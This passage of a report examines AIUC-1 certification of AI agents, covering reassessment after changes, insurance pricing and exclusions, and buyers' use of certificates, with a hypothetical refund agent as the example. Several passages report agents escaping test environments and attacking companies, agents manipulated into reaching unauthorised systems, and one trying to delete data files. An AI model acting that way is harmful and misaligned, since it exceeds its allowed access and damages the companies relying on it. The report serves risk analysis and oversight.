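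The standard also changes between audits. If AIUC keeps to its quarterly schedule, a company certified in March 2026 will face about four new releases by March 2027. It cannot leave all the changes until February. AIUC added A008, on leaked passwords and other credentials, in July, and a company that starts scanning for credentials a month before the audit will have only one month of records, regardless of its written policy.

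### What must be redone after a change

AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board to define a material change as one that could reasonably alter an AI system's risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved operating envelope or an earlier conclusion about the system. Its list of examples includes changes to:

- the model, its provider or its safety settings
- instructions, filters and data sources
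- tools and connected systems
- permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds
- memory and the ability to delegate
- monitoring and logging
- the number or type of customers
- the threats the system faces, including a serious incident

This is advice to financial institutions, and the certificate's own rules are narrower. AIUC-1's E004 requires approval for changes such as a new model, a material change to the agent's standing instructions, an added or removed guardrail, and a change in users' workflow.

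AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the company can prove which parts the change did not alter. For example, the company could show that the payment software has the same hash as before. Three likely changes to the refund agent would affect the evidence as follows.

| Evidence | New model | New payment tool | Limit raised from $200 to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | Update the version | Update the tools and permissions | Update the limit |
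| Tests of the agent's behaviour | Repeat all six kinds | Repeat prompt injection and tool-call tests; sample the rest | Attack refunds again, with more effort |
| Tests of the payment limit | Keep, if the payment software is unchanged | Repeat in full | Repeat around $1,000 |
| Permissions on the agent's account | Keep | Check again | Keep |
| Match between log and ledger | Check that the log records the new version | Repeat with the new ledger | Keep |
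| Supplier checks | Repeat, and get the developer's misuse tests | Check the payment company | Keep |
| Retailer's acceptance of the risk | Renew after the tests | Renew after the tests | Renew before the change |

A new model can change anything the agent writes or requests, so the old behaviour tests can't replace new ones. The payment software's refusal of 3,000 bad requests still counts as evidence, because it didn't depend on which model sent them. But if the old model made 12 bad requests in 1,000 attempts and the new one makes 100, the retailer is relying on that software far more than before. The software company can catch some unannounced model updates by running the same few dozen scenarios every night and investigating when the results change.

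The payment safeguards may not work with a new payment tool. The $200 limit may have been part of the old tool, and the fault that let two simultaneous refunds through may reappear in the new one. The new account may also allow store credit, which the scope statement forbids. E006 requires checks on model providers but not on payment companies, so the software company has to remember to check the payment company itself. Replies about the returns policy will probably stay the same, but the model reads a description of each tool it can use, and new text can change its behavior in unexpected ways, so the tester should rerun a sample of the other scenarios.

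Raising the refund limit is the easiest of the three changes to make and the easiest to overlook. The old behaviour tests remain accurate, but a failure rate the retailer could accept at a $200 limit may be unacceptable at $1,000. At 50 refunds a day, the most the agent can pay out without a person's approval rises from $10,000 to $50,000. Fraudsters also have more reason to keep trying, because each refund can be worth five times as much.

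None of E004's examples clearly covers this change. One is a 10% shift in the agent's test scores, but the limit is in the payment software, so changing it would not affect the agent's requests or scores. AIUC's list for financial institutions does cover the change, under transaction authority. AIUC adds that if a change takes a system outside its approved operating envelope, the institution should reconsider its decision before expanding use. The retailer should therefore review the risk before anyone changes the setting.

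The software company holds the certificate, but the retailer sets the limit and may change it without the software company ever hearing. Their contract can require notice, and the software can send an alert when the limit changes. At the next annual audit, the auditor can review the change histories of the agent and the payment software, identify the changes that could have affected a safeguard, and ask what the company retested after each one.

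## Using a certificate to insure an agent

Testing and audits reduce the risk from a refund agent but never remove it, so the software company or the retailer may want an insurer to take on part of the remaining risk. To decide whether to offer cover and at what price, the insurer's underwriter has to estimate how often the agent will cause a loss, how large the losses will be, and whether many clients could lose money at once.

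### What an underwriter can learn from the evidence

| What the underwriter estimates | Useful evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How often losses occur | Failure counts from tests; execution records matched with the payment company's ledger | Attacks nobody tried and errors nobody noticed |
| How large they are | The limits in the scope statement, tests of those limits, and the time staff need to spot and reverse a mistake | Legal costs, and harm that no software limit can cap |
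| Whether many clients could lose at once | The model version and suppliers in each client's scope statement | Faults in a shared model that no client can see |

The size of a loss is the easiest of these to estimate for the refund agent. The agent's limits cap the loss at about $70,000 if the retailer reviews refunds weekly. The underwriter can rely on that figure if testers have attacked the payment software directly and the limits held.

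Losses from a false statement have no such limit. Air Canada had to compensate one passenger after its chatbot misled him. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over claims in its AI search summaries. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) treat the two cases as signs that the worst losses are growing as companies give AI more consequential work.

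Frequency is harder to estimate because insurers have little claims history for agents. Trout and colleagues, who work at AIUC, insurers, universities and AI companies, propose that insurers use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of past claims, then adjust the price for the agent's safeguards and the sector it works in. They also suggest tying the premium to how much the client uses the agent, since use can jump when a pilot becomes a full service. The quarterly tests in AIUC-1 could supply the scores if the insurer sees the number of failures and not only that the agent passed.

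### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, AIUC announced that ElevenLabs had become the first company with an insurance policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. The policy can cover the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving a caller incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, lists data leaks, unauthorised advice and invented answers that cause financial loss among the risks. Clients buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most, and established insurers carry the risk.

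The announcement does not name the insurers or give the limit, the premium or the exclusions. It also leaves unclear who can claim. If a bank's voice agent misquotes a fee, the policy might pay the bank, or it might pay only ElevenLabs after the bank sues it. A bank relying on this cover would need to read the policy wording to find out.

NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* puts AIUC's maximum cover at $50 million. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, the main inputs for pricing are the audit report and the agent's history of changes. Companies with fewer open findings get higher limits or a smaller retention, which is the part of a loss the client pays before the insurer pays. If that description is right, AIUC sets prices and terms using details that a certification badge doesn't show.

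### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Most companies that use agents have no policy of this kind. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was under "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. AIUC has a commercial interest in replacing those policies, but insurers' behaviour suggests they are worried too.

The Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001), which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, issued a form in January 2026 that lets insurers exclude injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI from general liability policies. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that results from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's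 *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. If the refund agent told a customer to rewire the broken lamp instead of returning it, and the customer got a shock, a retailer with Berkley's exclusion would probably have to pay the claim itself.

Other policies may not fill the gap. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that cyber policies cover data breaches and ransomware, but typically not financial losses from invented answers. Technology errors and omissions policies, which cover faulty products and services, suit the vendors that supply AI rather than the businesses that deploy it. The software company might therefore have cover for a faulty refund agent while the retailer has none. The insurance broker Lockton describes a similar case in which a customer service chatbot makes incorrect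 warranty commitments without any breach or malicious activity. The law firm Fenwick's guide for policyholders, *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy independently, so a company can hold several policies and none of them may pay.

A certificate has no effect on an exclusion in an insurance policy. A retailer that buys a certified agent could still lose its general liability cover for everything the agent does if its insurer excludes AI agents when the policy renews.

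### Cyber insurance after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked real companies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that the incidents caused no known damage, but that MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers were reviewing their policy wording. Most were clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber said that a cyber policy still covers losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

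Some executives were discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Others were considering whether an agent that makes an expensive decision while working as designed has caused a cyber loss.

Policy definitions are the main difficulty. The law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits a flaw, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. Many policies depend on there being a hacker or unauthorised access, but here there was no hacker and the agent's access was initially authorised. A refund agent that pays a fraudster from its own account raises the same problem.

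Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals, because an insurer will need them to decide whether a policy applies. Under AIUC-1, records of human approvals are supplemental, so a company could pass its audit and still lack the evidence to support an insurance claim.

### Insurers that test agents themselves

Several insurers sell AI cover without relying on a certificate. Armilla, a specialist in AI risk, tests a client's models for weaknesses before offering cover and checks whether the client's risk management follows international standards, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis and mental health. Munich Re covers companies that design AI models and companies that use them.

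Standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized firms that covers agent losses outside standard cyber and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

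An insurer that runs its own tests can aim them at what its policy covers, and it has a reason to get them right because it pays the claims. But a client that asks five insurers for quotes may have to go through five assessments, and its customers learn nothing from any of them. A certificate can serve all five insurers and the customers. The two approaches work well together if the insurer reads the certification report first and then tests whatever the report has little evidence on, such as a newly connected payment tool.

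### A worked price

Suppose a large customer service agent carries out 1 million actions a year and a harmful error costs $500 on average. (All the figures are invented.) The expected loss is:

actions per year × harmful-error rate × average loss

At an error rate of 0.001%, the agent makes 10 harmful errors a year, costing $5,000, while at 0.06% it makes 600, costing $300,000. The evidence determines which rate an underwriter can justify.

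Under the 3/n rule, 5,000 tests without a failure are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.06%. The underwriter needs 300,000 tests without a failure to lower that bound to 0.001%.

| Evidence, with no harmful errors found | Highest rate it reasonably allows | Expected yearly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 certification tests | 0.06% | $300,000 |
| Four quarterly rounds of 5,000 new tests, with no change to the agent | 0.015% | $75,000 |
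| 300,000 real actions, each checked for errors | 0.001% | $5,000 |

The agent would complete 300,000 real actions in under four months, so execution records can narrow the range of possible prices much faster than tests can. But someone has to check the records for errors, and a log that omits some payments would make the agent look cheaper to insure than it is. Four months without incident are weak evidence about attacks, so an underwriter needs the records to price everyday mistakes and the tests to price attacks.

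The table also assumes that the tests are unrelated. If they were 100 scenarios with 50 versions of each, the bound could be as high as 3%, and the expected loss $15 million. No customer service company would pay a premium based on that figure. Narrow cover is harder to price for a similar reason. AIUC put ElevenLabs' agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, according to ElevenLabs. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417, and a category with no failures could still have an error rate as high as 0.7%. An insurer covering a client only for data leaks would have those 417 tests to go on, plus any evidence from the logs.

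An insurer that always charged for the worst case would lose its safest clients, who know they are paying too much, while always charging for the best case would attract careless ones. Insurers call this adverse selection, and the remedy is evidence that separates safe clients from risky ones.

The average loss per error can mislead as well. An average of $500 could mean that every error costs about $500, or that one error in 10,000 costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing. With 600 errors a year, the expected yearly loss is $300,000 in both cases. In the first case, the client could pay for the errors out of its normal budget, and a policy with a $10,000 retention per claim would never pay out. In the second, the client would have a loss about once every 17 years on average, and might not survive it without insurance. A certification report that lists failures by severity is therefore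 much more useful to an underwriter than one that gives a single failure rate.

### What cyber insurance shows

Cyber insurers have relied on security questionnaires and certificates for years, and some of this evidence seems to predict claims. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their cyber incidents. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and software were almost six times less likely to have had an incident. Insurers had been pressing clients hard to adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but companies that used it were only about 1.4 times less likely to have had an incident.

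The British government says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. HITRUST reported that more than 99% of the environments it had certified had no reported breach in 2024, though that figure has no comparison group. These numbers are good evidence that certified companies are better risks, which is what an underwriter wants to know. They are much weaker evidence that certification reduces risk, because companies that seek a certificate may be more careful to begin with.

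Agent certificates don't yet have even this much evidence, because nobody has published claims rates for certified and uncertified agents. AIUC and its insurers will be the first to have these figures, and publishing them would make the certificate more credible than publishing another count of simulations would.

#### False answers on an application

In 2022, Travelers, an American insurer, asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Rescission treats a policy as though it had never existed. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for access to its systems, and its chief executive had signed the statement. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers investigated and alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. The manufacturer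 agreed to the rescission within weeks, so the allegation never went to trial.

A company that insures an agent could unintentionally misstate the agent's controls on its application. Suppose a retailer writes that "a person approves every refund above $200", but twelve larger refunds went out without approval one afternoon when the approval queue was down. After a big loss, the insurer's investigators would find those refunds in the payment company's ledger. The retailer would be safer giving the insurer the auditor's report, which records the exception and the fix. It should also tell the insurer if it raises the approval limit to $1,000 during the policy year, because the insurer based its price on the old limit.

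One of the better arguments for using certification in insurance is that an auditor who reads the approval records before the policy starts may find a gap while it is still cheap to fix. In the Travelers case, the insurer learned of the problem only after the attack, when its client needed the money.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes how cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire, often with help from the cloud companies that host those systems. But insurers were slow to require basic safeguards, which Trout and colleagues blame on competition. They argue that firmer minimum requirements could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware that raised premiums in 2020 and 2021.

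### Whether insurance makes agents safer

Goldman quotes Kvist's view that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because insurers can require clients to take certain steps. The best precedent Trout and colleagues give is anaesthesia. American malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s anaesthetists and insurers responded by pooling confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed the resulting practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts regard the project as a major reason.

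A 25% discount might not persuade many agent developers to get an AIUC-1 certificate. Why You Should Join puts the cost of a SOC 2 audit at $20,000 to $60,000. If an AIUC-1 certificate cost $20,000, the discount would cover that only for a developer whose premium was at least $80,000. A small company with a $5,000 premium would save $1,250. It may still seek the certificate to win customers, or because no insurer will cover it otherwise, and those are probably stronger incentives than the discount.

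*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on the record of cyber insurance. Trout quotes its view that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce risk, and agrees with part of the diagnosis. Insured companies may take more risks because someone else will pay. Insurers may also get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout reports that, after some cyber incidents, insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the client's chance of losing a lawsuit but made it more likely to suffer the same attack again.

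#### The shortage of loss data

Trout considers the lack of past claims a distraction, because every new risk lacks them and people can test AI systems cheaply. Insurers of nuclear power plants had very little data in the 1970s, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000.

The comparison is encouraging, but agents change faster than reactors did. Evidence from one model may not apply to its replacement six months later, so an insurer can collect claims for years and still have little data about the agents it currently covers. Public incident data do not help much either. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025, incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over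 the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

If an insurer cannot tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, their developers pay similar premiums and gain little from improving them. Trout argues that even crude premiums help somewhat because a company pays more when it uses its agents more, which discourages reckless expansion. This might lead to fewer agents, but not necessarily better ones. Kvist told TBPN that AIUC expects to lose money at first while it gathers data. During that period, AIUC-linked premiums may reflect its wish to grow as much as the risk of each agent.

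#### One model, many clients

An insurer normally survives because its clients do not all have losses in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, the chance that the total exceeds $20 million is less than 1 in 500, so an insurer with $50 million in reserve is quite safe. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single fault in it causes every loss, the expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

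Real portfolios fall somewhere in between, though probably closer to the bad case than insurers would like. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error. The Royal Gazette reports a similar warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that AI failures, unlike hurricanes, can spread across industries and borders instantly. Platforms add to the problem. A fault in ElevenLabs' platform, for example, could affect any of the more than three million voice agents its customers have deployed there.

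Certification does little about this. Each of the 1,000 companies could hold a valid certificate based on careful audits without anyone having examined what would happen if the shared model failed. An insurer can at least use the scope statements to count how many of its clients run the same model version.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the companies that supply the models. This would protect insurers but weaken the claim that insurance makes agents safer. The retailer would have no cover for a failure it could not have prevented, and the model's developer would not face a higher premium for causing it. The exclusion would also lead to disputes. If the refund agent started refunding undamaged lamps the day after a model update, the insurer would blame the update and the retailer might blame a change to the software company's instructions.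 Without a log of the model version and the instructions behind each refund, neither could prove its case.

Insurers can still reward safeguards that work whatever the model does. If 1,000 retailers each use payment software that caps unapproved refunds at $10,000 a day, and each can spot a fault and pause its agent within a day, a fault that hits all of them at once costs at most $10 million in unapproved refunds.

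## Relying on a certificate when buying an agent

An insurer can spread the cost of misjudging one agent over many clients, but a company that buys the wrong agent bears most of the damage itself. Suppose a furniture chain wants the refund agent for its online shop. It could refuse to consider any agent without a certificate, accept the certificate in place of part of its security questionnaire, or read the report behind the certificate as one input to its own review. The more of its own checks the chain skips, the more it matters whether the certificate covers the agent it will actually run.

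### Purchasing rules and claims of demand

Governments set some of the clearest entry conditions for suppliers. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials certificates for some contracts that involve personal information. In the United States, federal policy steers agencies towards cloud services with FedRAMP authorisation. Like SOC 2, both schemes cover ordinary IT security, not how an agent behaves.

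Some public buyers depend on vendors' self-reports. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of these reports with participants from vendors and city governments, notes that disclosure is now commonly proposed, and sometimes legally required, in public procurement and AI regulation. A self-report can describe what a product is for, but the city has only the vendor's word that the product's safeguards work.

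Some internationally active banks go further, according to a June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). They ask outside AI suppliers for standard disclosures, often on a form called an AI card, with more detail for riskier uses. If a supplier leaves gaps, the bank may accept an outside attestation, negotiate an indemnity or run extra tests. It also checks the supplier's release notes for new AI features the bank has not approved. A certificate can fill some of the gaps, but the bank still puts the product through the same checks as AI it builds itself.

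Some banks also "certify" agents internally. Staff review an agent, approve it for use within set boundaries and record its status in the bank's inventory. No outside body has to take part, so a vendor should not present this certification as independent assurance.

The evidence of demand for AIUC-1 is weaker. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, says it suits organisations whose customers or procurement teams are pressing them to demonstrate AI governance. Fini, which sells customer service agents, writes that most regulated buyers end up asking for certificates for both the agent and the company behind it. Both organisations benefit if buyers ask for AIUC-1, and neither statement identifies a buyer whose rules require it. Zeltser writes more cautiously in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that buyers' requests would be the clearest reason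 to pursue the certificate. A vendor deciding whether to pay for one can ask its largest prospective customers what they would accept.

### The FSB's consultation and final report

In its June consultation, the FSB treated certificates as useful but limited. It wrote that certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 provide assurance about how a supplier governs its AI. It also noted that model cards, in which developers describe their models, may explain how an agent was built but not how a bank can connect it safely to its own systems. A bank that can't get enough information can test more before launch, begin with low-risk uses or require stricter approval of certain actions. If these steps don't reduce the risk enough, the bank may decide not to buy the agent.

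AIUC asked the FSB to state that suppliers' certificates and model cards "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use of AI is properly configured and controlled. The request carries some weight because it comes from a certifier, but it also serves AIUC's interests. The proposed sentence concerns "provider-level" certificates, which fits ISO/IEC 42001 better than AIUC-1, and it suggests independent review of individual uses where appropriate, which AIUC could sell. The same caution still applies to AIUC-1, because the furniture chain will have its own limits and data.

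For high-risk uses, AIUC also proposed that the department that wants the agent make the case for it, a separate team challenge the tests and limits, and internal audit check whether the safeguards work. The institution would bring in outside assessors if it lacked the skills, independence or access to do this itself. The furniture chain could do a simpler version of this by having someone outside the customer service department approve the purchase.

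GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, asked the FSB to stay with broad principles and not turn its practices and case studies into prescriptive rules, so that firms could keep their flexibility.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes 12 voluntary practices, with revisions on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Neither article reports whether the FSB adopted AIUC's sentence about certificates.

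The FSB recommends an approval step that AIUC-1 does not require, so a bank could buy a certified agent that lacks it. Because the practices are voluntary, the bank could also buy an agent with no certificate, subject to its own regulator's rules.

### Reading the report before buying

The furniture chain wants the refund agent to have a limit of $1,000 per order instead of the first retailer's $200, because sofas cost more than lamps. Unlike the first retailer, it also wants the agent to read customers' payment details, so the agent can tell them which card or bank account will receive the money. The software company earned its certificate in March 2026, and it is now December.

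The chain should ask for the auditor's full report and AIUC's latest test report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the software company refuses, the chain can instead use the measures the FSB suggests for banks, but a refusal is also a good reason to look at other suppliers.

**Matching the scope and version.** Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. The scope statement covers only version 2.3 in the first retailer's shop, so the chain's agent would fall outside it even with identical settings. If the software company now also sells version 2.5, which runs on a newer model, that version would fall outside it too.

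The chain should read the exceptions and test dates. AIUC attacked version 2.3 in March and version 2.5 in September, so the chain should rely on the September results. The March audit came before AIUC added A008, on leaked credentials, so the chain should ask what the software company has done about leaked credentials since. The chain's staff will use the approval queue whose outage let twelve unapproved refunds through, so the chain also needs evidence that someone has tested the fix.

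**The chain can list the missing supplemental controls.** The most important is the full record of the agent's actions. If the agent revealed payment details and the log did not include what it had read, the chain might have to warn every customer whose details the agent could have read. The chain's contract can require the software company to keep this record.

The chain should ask for notice before the software company changes the model, the standing instructions or the tools, except for urgent security fixes. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The chain should also ask to be told promptly if the agent fails a quarterly test or loses its certificate.

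**Buyers should test the configured agent.** According to DIGIT, one large life insurer in the FSB's report found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The furniture chain should test version 2.5 on a copy of its shop with invented customers, its own returns policy, the $1,000 limit and the payment-details tool. If 300 varied attempts to get a stranger's details all fail, the chain can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. At three minutes each, the 300 attempts would take an employee 15 hours.

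### Which findings still hold

The certificate still has some value to the chain, even though it wants a different set-up, because some findings concern the software company and apply to every customer. Others depend on the first retailer's staff, settings or payment company.

| Finding in the reports | Does it hold for the furniture chain? | What the chain should do |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised engineers can change the agent's code | Yes, as of the March audit | Ask whether the process has changed |
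| The payment software rejected 3,000 requests that broke the $200 limit | Partly, if the software is the same | Repeat the test around $1,000 |
| Pairs of simultaneous refunds no longer exceed the limit | Yes, if the software is the same | Compare its hash with the one in the report |
| Testers got the agent to request an unauthorised refund in 12 of 1,000 attempts | As a rough guide | Test again with the chain's policy and prices |
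| The agent revealed no payment details | No, because it had no access to them | Run new tests |
| The agent's account can only issue refunds | No, because the chain's account will have other permissions | Check the new account |
| The agent's log matches the payment ledger | No, because the chain has its own ledger | Match every refund in the first month |
| Staff had good reasons for the 25 approvals the auditor read | No, because they worked for another retailer | Sample its own staff's approvals |

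The result for unauthorised refunds is the easiest to misuse, because the agent may not be more careful with larger sums. An experienced employee would probably take more care over a $950 sofa than a $40 cushion, but CNA reports that the FSB removed advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. The chain therefore needs tests at its own prices. The higher limit also raises the maximum the agent could pay out between weekly reviews to $350,000.

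The chain could reasonably buy the agent but start with the $200 limit and no access to payment details. If eight refunds a day fall between $200 and $1,000, and an employee takes three minutes to check each one, the checks take about 146 hours a year, which costs $3,650 at $25 an hour.

After 90 days, the employee would have checked 720 of these refunds. If none was wrong, the agent's true error rate on them could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, removing the check would let through about 12 wrong refunds a year, worth up to $12,000. On these figures, the chain should keep the check longer than 90 days.

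The chain can also narrow its request for payment details. To tell a customer which card will receive a refund, the agent needs only the card's last four digits. If the tool returns only those digits, and only for the signed-in customer, even a successful attack on the model cannot get a stranger's card number from that tool. The chain can check this restriction directly with a few dozen requests. Full card numbers would also bring the agent within the scope of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard.

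### What vendors disclose without a certificate

A buyer considering an uncertified agent often has little public evidence about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. No information was found for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%), which also covered matters such as price and technical features. Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to its underlying model.

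The researchers gave each developer four weeks to correct its entry. About 23% responded in some form, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

The researchers looked only at public information and did not test the agents themselves, so a developer with an empty entry may still have tested its agents. A vendor may share results privately with a serious buyer. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, such as the refund agent, and includes mostly large or popular developers, so smaller vendors may disclose more or less than these figures suggest.

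Documents about the underlying model may not fill the gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined documentation for models that anyone can download. The safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing test methods or observed failures. The amount of safety information in a card depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity, so a buyer can't assume that a widely used model is well documented.

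In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for "agent cards" that list an agent's tools, its level of autonomy and evidence that it can reach only the data and tools it needs. The furniture chain could ask an uncertified vendor to complete such a card, then check it against the permissions on the agent's account. This would take a few hours and might reveal more than a certificate for a different set-up, although it would not show how the agent responds to an attack.

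### Benefits and costs to buyers

A certificate's main benefit is that buyers don't all have to repeat the same checks. Suppose 40 retailers are considering the refund agent, and each would spend 20 hours checking the software company's encryption, staff access and plans for security breaches. If they all accept the auditor's findings on those subjects, they save 800 hours, and the software company answers the questions once instead of 40 times. Each retailer still has to check its own limits, data and staff.

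Small buyers may gain the most from a certificate. A shop with five employees has little chance of persuading a vendor to show it the code, and probably could not interpret it. The shop is also likely to accept the vendor's standard settings, so its agent will probably be closer to the one AIUC tested than the furniture chain's. But it may lack the time to read a long audit report, so a one-page scope statement would help it more than a badge.

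Buyers can also read too much into outside testing. Raconteur writes that procurement teams may at first have been reassured by the British government's testing of AI models, but that the organisation deploying a service must still do its own checks. Buyers can misread an agent's certificate just as easily. The danger is greatest if a buyer requires a certificate before considering a product and its staff assume that any certified product has already been fully reviewed.

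Requiring a certificate as an entry condition also favours large vendors. If a certificate cost $20,000, it would take 40% of the annual revenue of a vendor with five customers paying $10,000 a year each, but only 1% of the revenue of one with 200 such customers. The smaller vendor might therefore miss the buyer's shortlist even if its agent were safer.

Relying on one certifier can make a buyer's checks look more varied than they are. If the chain bought certified agents for refunds, deliveries and stock, its three certificates would all depend on the same tester. Its own tests should therefore focus on attacks that AIUC's reports do not describe. AIUC has suggested that authorities and the industry develop pooled assurance, in which several institutions could share the cost of examining a common supplier. This would reduce repeated work without making AIUC the only source of evidence, provided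 the institutions choose their own assessors.

Vendors argue that certification speeds purchases, but no published measurements yet support this. Fini argues that an agent-level standard reveals gaps that a questionnaire misses, but concedes that certification adds procurement time and requires engineering work that produces no new features. Testing the claim about speed would require comparing how long buyers take to sign contracts with certified and uncertified vendors of similar agents.

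There is also no good evidence yet that AIUC-1 reduces incidents. Schellman became the first authorised auditor only in February 2026, so there has been little time to collect it. A large platform could compare incidents per thousand conversations before and after an agent was certified, though model updates in that period would make the result harder to interpret.

A buyer that wants an entry condition can word it to accept evidence equivalent to a certificate. AIUC itself told the FSB that institutions should be able to use an equivalent method if the scope, the assessor's competence and independence, the tests, the findings and the limitations are transparent. A ten-person vendor could then submit an independent tester's report on the exact agent the furniture chain plans to run, with the $1,000 limit and the payment-details tool switched on.
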